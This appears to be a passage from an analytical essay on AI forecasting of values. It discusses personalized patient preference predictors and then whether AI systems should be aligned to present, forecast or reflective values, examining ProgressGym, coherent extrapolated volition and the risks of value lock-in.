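In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use surveys of other people to estimate a patient's wishes from traits such as age, education and religion. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler suggested that the predictor could inform a discussion, serve as a default that relatives can reject, or serve as a default that only compelling reasons can override.

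Brian Earp and colleagues propose a language-model version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would train a model on a patient's emails, posts and medical records, and perhaps on choices the patient made in hypothetical cases, then use it to predict what the patient would want. They think even the statistical version might predict a patient's wishes more accurately than most relatives do, and the Swiss figures make this plausible.

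There appears to be no published test of how accurately the language-model version predicts patients' choices. In March 2026, Funer and Hempeler reported only that researchers had begun to study its feasibility. With other digital twins, adding hundreds of a person's own answers to a few demographic facts sometimes barely improved predictions. If the same is true of treatment wishes, the personalized language model may do little better than Rid and Wendler's survey model.

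*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises the more basic objection that training a model to write like a patient doesn't ensure that it will predict her choices correctly. Its predictions should be right when her messages contain relevant statements, for example about religion or how much risk she would accept, but then a relative could find and read those messages instead.

Testing a predictor on the patients who need it is also difficult. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that once people have lost capacity, nobody can check what they would have wanted, and that those who recover judge the treatment with hindsight. Researchers could register predictions before planned operations and afterwards ask patients who temporarily lost capacity whether the predictions were right, though hindsight would still affect the answers.

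*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) distinguishes a patient's present wishes about a future illness from the wishes of the person she will be when she has it. Surveys of healthy people record only present wishes, which also limits any predictor trained on them. To predict the later wishes, a model would need data from people surveyed both before and during an illness.

### Autonomy, consent and privacy

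Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction deserves less authority than a directive. A directive is better evidence, because the patient formed and stated the wish. It is also a decision, which a prediction is not, just as correctly predicting that Hanna would have signed a contract doesn't mean she signed it. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who give deliberate choice more moral weight than mere evidence of preference.

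Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. They reply that respect comes in degrees and that their predictor is meant for patients who left no instructions, when the alternative is a relative's guess. That answers the objection as long as the predictor never conflicts with a directive. But a model that forecasts value drift might conflict with one by predicting that the patient would have changed her mind since signing. If the forecast prevailed, nobody could rely on a directive, because a later version of the software might override it. It would be better to treat a forecast of drift as a reason to ask a patient to review her directive while she still can.

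Patients may also care how others reach a decision for them. Someone might prefer a loving daughter's mistaken choice to a correct one from a computer. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using predictors, but they generally wanted to decide how to use them. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The simplest remedy is to ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, which relatives may overrule it, and what should happen if its prediction is uncertain.

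Privacy is harder to protect, because a forecast can reveal things that a person never disclosed. Hanna might be willing to have a model trained on her emails, but not to have her husband learn from it that she will probably lose her faith, or an insurer learn that she would refuse costly treatment. Her emails also contain messages from other people, who haven't agreed to this use. Earp and colleagues suggest letting patients decide which sources to include and how much weight to give each. A hospital could also keep the model sealed until the patient loses capacity, and then use it only for the question at hand.

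These safeguards depend on consent, which can become outdated. Hanna might happily agree at 30 to let a company forecast her values for the rest of her life, then find the idea intrusive at 60. If the model predicted this change, the company would have a reason to stop. Asking her again every few years would be more reliable than predicting whether she still agrees, and she should be able to delete the model whenever she likes. If she loses the capacity to consent, the company will have to rely on her last answer.

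## Whether AI should be aligned to a society's forecast values

Aligning an AI system means making it act in keeping with people's values. Like Hanna's assistant, a developer who does this for a whole country has to decide whether to serve the values people have now or the ones they will have later. But people in a country also disagree with one another, and nobody can ask them all.

### Three possible targets

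Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults would accept a neighbour from a certain religious minority. False rumours about the minority are spreading, and a forecaster correctly predicts that acceptance will fall to 45 percent in ten years. If the same adults learned that the rumours were false and had time to think about it, 75 percent would accept one.

| Target | Share who would accept the neighbour |
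|---|---|
| Values people hold now | 60% |
| Values they will in fact hold | 45% |
| Values they would hold after better information and reflection | 75% |

Suppose a society is forecast to become more prejudiced against a minority, and a landlord asks an AI system to word an advert so that members of the minority won't apply. A system aligned to the forecast values has more reason to help than one aligned to present values, and a system aligned to people's reflective values has the least. Even if the forecast is perfect, following it takes the system further from what people would want if they knew the truth.

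The last two targets are easy to confuse when they seem to give the same answer. The February 2026 proposal behind the forecasts of sixteen American attitudes first asks where values are heading, and counts it as an advantage over philosophical ideals that surveys can check the answer. But it treats the 2024 fall in acceptance of same-sex relations as short-term noise and turns to what people would value after long reflection in a world without scarcity. That replaces the second target with the third, which surveys can't check. No survey result can count against the forecast if a rise confirms the trend and a fall is dismissed as noise.

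### Why look beyond today's values?

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. If developers had been able to do this in 1800 with slave owners as the raters, the model would have learned to defend slavery to users who asked about it. Some of today's ordinary practices may look as bad in two hundred years, and today's raters can't tell which ones.

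Retraining the model as opinions change, the obvious remedy, might still fix present values in place. In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, an undated funding proposal, Qiu warns that even repeated RLHF could do this by surrounding people with like-minded AI systems. For example, if a model had been trained on the values of 1800, the people rating its answers in 1850 would have grown up talking to it. In a simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, AI assistants held people back in this way, though researchers have measured only a small influence in everyday use.

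The February 2026 proposal would keep human feedback for present requests and add forecasts as longer-term targets. It recommends forecasting a range of possible future values, choosing actions that would be acceptable across that range, and updating the forecasts with each new survey. It doesn't specify how to turn a forecast into behaviour, which it lists as a limitation. For example, if 55 percent of people will accept something and 45 percent won't, an AI system that follows the majority would act differently from one that seeks a compromise.

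The philosopher John Danaher makes a broader case for studying future values in *Axiological Futurism*. He distinguishes how values will change from how they should, and argues that the first question matters whatever one thinks about the second. Someone who believes in timeless moral truths has to allow for changes in how well people grasp them, and anyone sure that today's values are right should want to know what threatens them. In the example of the neighbours, someone with that confidence would use the forecast to fight the rumours.

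Danaher, who doesn't expect precise forecasts, wants researchers to map the directions values could take and plan for several of them. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, replies that this research should focus on disagreements and on comparing different theories of value. That focus would suit the developer's problem, because a single forecast average hides the disagreement the AI system has to deal with.

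### Learning from nine centuries of text

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed attempt to build forecasting into training. It uses 38 gigabytes of books, laws, letters and other texts from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries, the team further trained two sizes of Llama 3, an open language model, on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. The team measures each model's values with 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, loyalties and views of the world, and condenses the answers into 19 scores. Two models whose scores have the same proportions get a similarity of 1.

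An AI model then goes through the centuries in order and faces one of three tasks.

- **Follow:** learn each century's preferences and match that century's values.
- **Predict:** learn the same preferences, but get more credit for resembling later centuries.
- **Co-evolve:** influence the simulated people, who also learn from the AI model's answers, and get credit if their values come to resemble those of later centuries.

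The team tried two kinds of algorithm. "Lifelong" algorithms retrain the AI model on each new century's preferences. "Extrapolative" algorithms extend the trend. If the simulated people preferred answer B in one century and answer A in the next, these algorithms predict an even stronger preference for A later and repeat that comparison in the training data.

The table shows the best scores with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without first building a separate model of what people like. The extrapolative algorithm in the table is the more complex of the two the team tested.

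| Task | Full score | Lifelong | Extrapolative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Co-evolve | 45 | 36.7 | 39.0 |

With DPO, extrapolation did slightly worse than retraining at prediction, the task it was designed for, and somewhat better at co-evolution. With RLHF, extrapolation beat retraining at prediction by 29.5 to 23.3, but both scores were lower than retraining's score with DPO. In the co-evolution task, extrapolation with RLHF damaged the model too badly to be scored. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

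They also found that a simpler "first-order" extrapolation never performed best, and took this as a sign that moral progress is complicated. But by their main definition, a first-order forecast repeats the latest century unchanged, which is what the lifelong algorithm does. In an appendix theorem, they instead treat the first-order method as a straight-line trend. If the code follows the main definition, the first-order and lifelong results differ only by chance.

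A bigger problem is how the prediction task defines progress. For each century, the scoring takes the AI model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and adds these up. With three centuries, a model whose similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, from earliest to latest, gets 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0. A model with the same similarities in reverse order gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. A model that ignored the historical data and always answered like the 21st century would get full marks, even if people had become crueller by then. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because they assume no direction of progress in advance, but they do assume that later values are better.

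Modern text also influenced the historical models. Unlike TypewriterLM, they began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on text from the modern internet. Another modern model cleaned the old texts and translated them into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the larger 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a person from the 13th century. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends poorly. They also point out that extending a trend can't produce a new moral idea, and new ideas seem to have driven much of past progress.

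Researchers later looked for the feedback loop among real users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the variety of concepts in people's messages to chatbots dropped after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. This is evidence of narrowing, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, and less variety in people's messages doesn't show that their values have become fixed.

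### What people would want on reflection

The best-known version of the third target is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The proposal doesn't rely on historical trends. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision but not give him what he wants, and he would agree as soon as he saw inside the boxes.

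Supplying one missing fact wouldn't settle most moral questions, so Yudkowsky describes three ways the extrapolation can become unreliable. "Spread" means a person's improved self might reach any of several conclusions. "Muddle" means the person would be dissatisfied either way, like someone who doesn't want a banana once he has one but complains if he doesn't get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now. The system should act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, and leave options open where they don't.

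When a reader asked whether his proposal meant extending trends in the values of past and present people, Yudkowsky answered that he meant detailed models of individual minds. The system would estimate what each person would think after learning certain facts, or after another fifty years of growing up. ProgressGym's data therefore can't provide the models his proposal needs, even if its trends are accurate.

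Somebody also has to decide what counts as improving a mind. Learning that the diamond is in box B is an easy case, but it is much less clear whether reflection should include religious retreats, a year of poverty or a thousand novels. If people choose the procedure, they do so using their unimproved views, and they may disagree with one another. Letting their improved selves choose is circular, since we need a procedure to find out what those selves think. People's approval after going through the procedure isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing would also produce approval. The essay *coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises this objection by asking where the process should start, how it should run and on what basis anyone could settle either question.

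Yudkowsky answers that the first procedure only needs to be good enough to identify the procedure people would prefer, which can then replace it. But he accepts that different starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and that the programmers' choice of starting point could have enormous consequences.

The order of reflection could matter too. Suppose people rate how lenient courts should be from 0 to 100, starting at 50, and each testimony they hear moves them halfway towards the speaker's view. If they hear a victim who favours 0 and then a former prisoner who favours 100, they go to 25 and finish at 62.5. If they hear the same testimonies in the opposite order, they go to 75 and finish at 37.5.

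If someone reached different conclusions on a question of fact depending on the order in which they saw the evidence, we would call this a reasoning error and correct it, since the same evidence should support the same conclusion in any order. The right correction is harder to identify when experiences change what someone cares about. A person who falls in love with a city and then with a quiet village may end up with different values from a person who visits the village first, and neither has made a mistake. Averaging over every possible order would give one answer, but someone would have to justify using the average.

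### What a survey can check

A claim about the values people will actually hold can be checked against a later wave of a panel survey. If a forecaster says that 45 percent will accept the neighbour in ten years, the survey may show that 58 percent do. No wave will record how the same people would answer after ideal reflection, so the 75 percent in the example can't be checked.

Researchers could test a small part of the claim by registering a forecast of a panel's answers, then giving a randomly chosen half of the panel accurate information about the minority and several weekends to discuss it. This would show whether a model can predict the effects of those weekends, but not whether the weekends were the right kind of reflection or whether people would think the same after another year of discussion.

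People can't reliably check the result by inspecting it either. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the outcome before the system acts and could only approve or reject it. But he points out that Americans of 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who rejected everything shocking would therefore also block moral improvement, while one who accepted shocking results on trust would offer no protection if the extrapolation had gone wrong.

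### Are rich people a preview of abundance?

The February 2026 proposal uses income data as evidence about the third target. It draws on the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people who grow materially secure care less about order and survival and more about autonomy and tolerance. It reports a 24-point gap between income groups in the General Social Survey, with richer respondents giving more liberal answers. If AI makes everyone rich, the argument goes, most people's values should move towards those that rich people hold now.

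Comparing rich and poor people doesn't show how getting richer would change their values, just as comparing age groups doesn't show how ageing would. Rich and poor people also differ in education, age, health and where they live. Suppose that 70 percent of graduates and 30 percent of everyone else accept something, whatever their income, and that rich people are more likely to be graduates. Rich people will then be more likely to accept it, even though income makes no difference among people with the same education.

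| Group | Graduates | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Richest quarter | 75% | 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60% |
| Poorest quarter | 15% | 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 30 = 36% |

The gap is 24 points, but doubling everyone's income would not change anyone's answer. The proposal's limitations section lists education and city living as possible explanations, although the proposal says elsewhere that the gap is more than a correlation. A panel study could better test whether income changes people's answers by following them before and after a large inheritance or lottery win, and comparing them with similar people who received neither.

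Even a real effect of income might not carry over to a world of abundance. Being rich today partly means having more than other people, which can't be true of everyone. Rich people also have their own interests, such as low taxes on wealth, and security may make some of them less aware of other people's troubles. Most importantly, having money doesn't mean a person has reflected on their values. The income gap might help forecast what people will think in a richer society, but that is the second target again.

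### Prediction, progress and power

Even an excellent forecast that people will approve of something doesn't make it right, as the falling acceptance of the neighbour shows. Danaher notes that American judges have sometimes reached decisions partly out of a wish to be on the "right side of history". That wish makes sense only if society's values improve over time.

A defender of aligning AI to forecast values could reply that a forecast is evidence even if it isn't a justification. If opinions usually change because people learn something, a predicted change suggests there is something we haven't learned yet. But this argument works only when we know why the change will happen, because a trend line looks the same whether its cause is better information or a successful rumour. Once we know the reason, we can judge it directly and no longer need the forecast.

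The belief that past changes were mostly improvements has a similar weakness, because we judge them by the values they produced. Suppose a society's values $v$ wander at random, with independent steps of variance $\sigma^2$ each century. The average squared distance between today's values and those of $k$ centuries ago is

$$E\,(v_{\text{now}} - v_{\text{now}-k})^2 = k\sigma^2.$$

The society's values would therefore appear, on average, to have moved steadily closer to its present ones, even though nothing was guiding them. Its members might easily call that progress, and they would have done so whatever values they had ended up with.

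The end of slavery was surely more than a random step. Enslaved people suffered terribly, claims that they were inferior were false, and opponents of slavery gave arguments that don't depend on when one lives. These reasons to think abolition was right would have been just as good in a century when opinion was moving the other way. Someone who wants AI systems to learn from moral progress should probably have them study such reasons. Qiu and colleagues mention using AI to help with moral philosophy as an alternative to extending trends.

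Forecasts that depend on a scenario also give power to whoever picks it. The February 2026 proposal acknowledges that values forecast for a world of plenty with democratic debate will differ from those forecast for a world of inequality and polarised media. A developer who wants a liberal AI system can choose the first scenario, or assume a century of wars to get a strict one, and in either case present the result as the output of a model. Nobody voted for either scenario, and an AI system that acts on the forecast may help make it come true.

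The proposal's remedies are public disclosure of the scenarios and methods, regular checks against new surveys, a process of appeal, and a ban on using forecasts to override people's stated preferences without a democratic mandate. The ban does the most to limit abuse, but it also removes much of the reason for forecasting. Slave owners in 1800 would have clearly stated a preference for slavery, and they would have held the votes. If voters must approve every departure from their present values, they can consult the forecast, but it can't be used to correct their errors without their consent. This is a real drawback, though a developer with the power to overrule voters might also be mistaken, and would be much harder to remove.

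Forecasts are likely to be least accurate for the people who fare worst under today's values. If a group makes up 2 percent of a country, a sample of 1,500 contains about 30 of its members, and the standard error for an evenly divided question is about 9 percentage points. Language models don't make up for such small samples, since they do best on populations that are well represented in English text. More than 99 percent of the documents in ProgressGym are in English, and few medieval peasants or enslaved people left books. Surveys could include more people from neglected groups, but nothing can recover most of what earlier generations failed to record. Children and people not yet born can't answer surveys.

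### Safer uses for the same forecasts

A forecast of a society's values can be useful without becoming a target. For example, it can make an AI system less sure that present attitudes will last. Suppose the system advises a government on a rule that depends on public support. A permanent version is worth 10 if support lasts and −10 if it collapses, while a version that expires after five years is worth 7 either way, because renewing it takes effort. If $p$ is the probability of a collapse, the permanent rule is worth $10 - 20p$ on average, so the temporary one is better whenever $p$ is above 0.15. The forecaster only needs to judge whether $p$ is above that threshold, not what people will think in five years. Past forecasting errors, including the large ones about attitudes to same-sex relations, can help to estimate $p$.

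Developers can also use forecasts to decide when to ask people again. A developer might normally consult the public every four years, but do so after one year on questions where models predict rapid change or give conflicting forecasts. A wrong forecast would then lead to an unnecessary survey or a late one, and people's actual answers would still decide what the system does. The developer should set a maximum gap between consultations in advance, so that nobody can keep postponing one that looks likely to go badly. Poorly recorded groups need extra interviews whatever the forecast, because a forecast of little change may only reflect a lack of data.

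Keeping options open needs the least forecasting skill, since it makes sense whenever people might change their minds and a decision is hard to undo. But deciding to wait can also harm people. A government that had kept its options open on slavery would have left people enslaved while it waited. Delay is easier to defend when the people it harms have agreed to it, and a forecast of what everyone else will think cannot replace that agreement.
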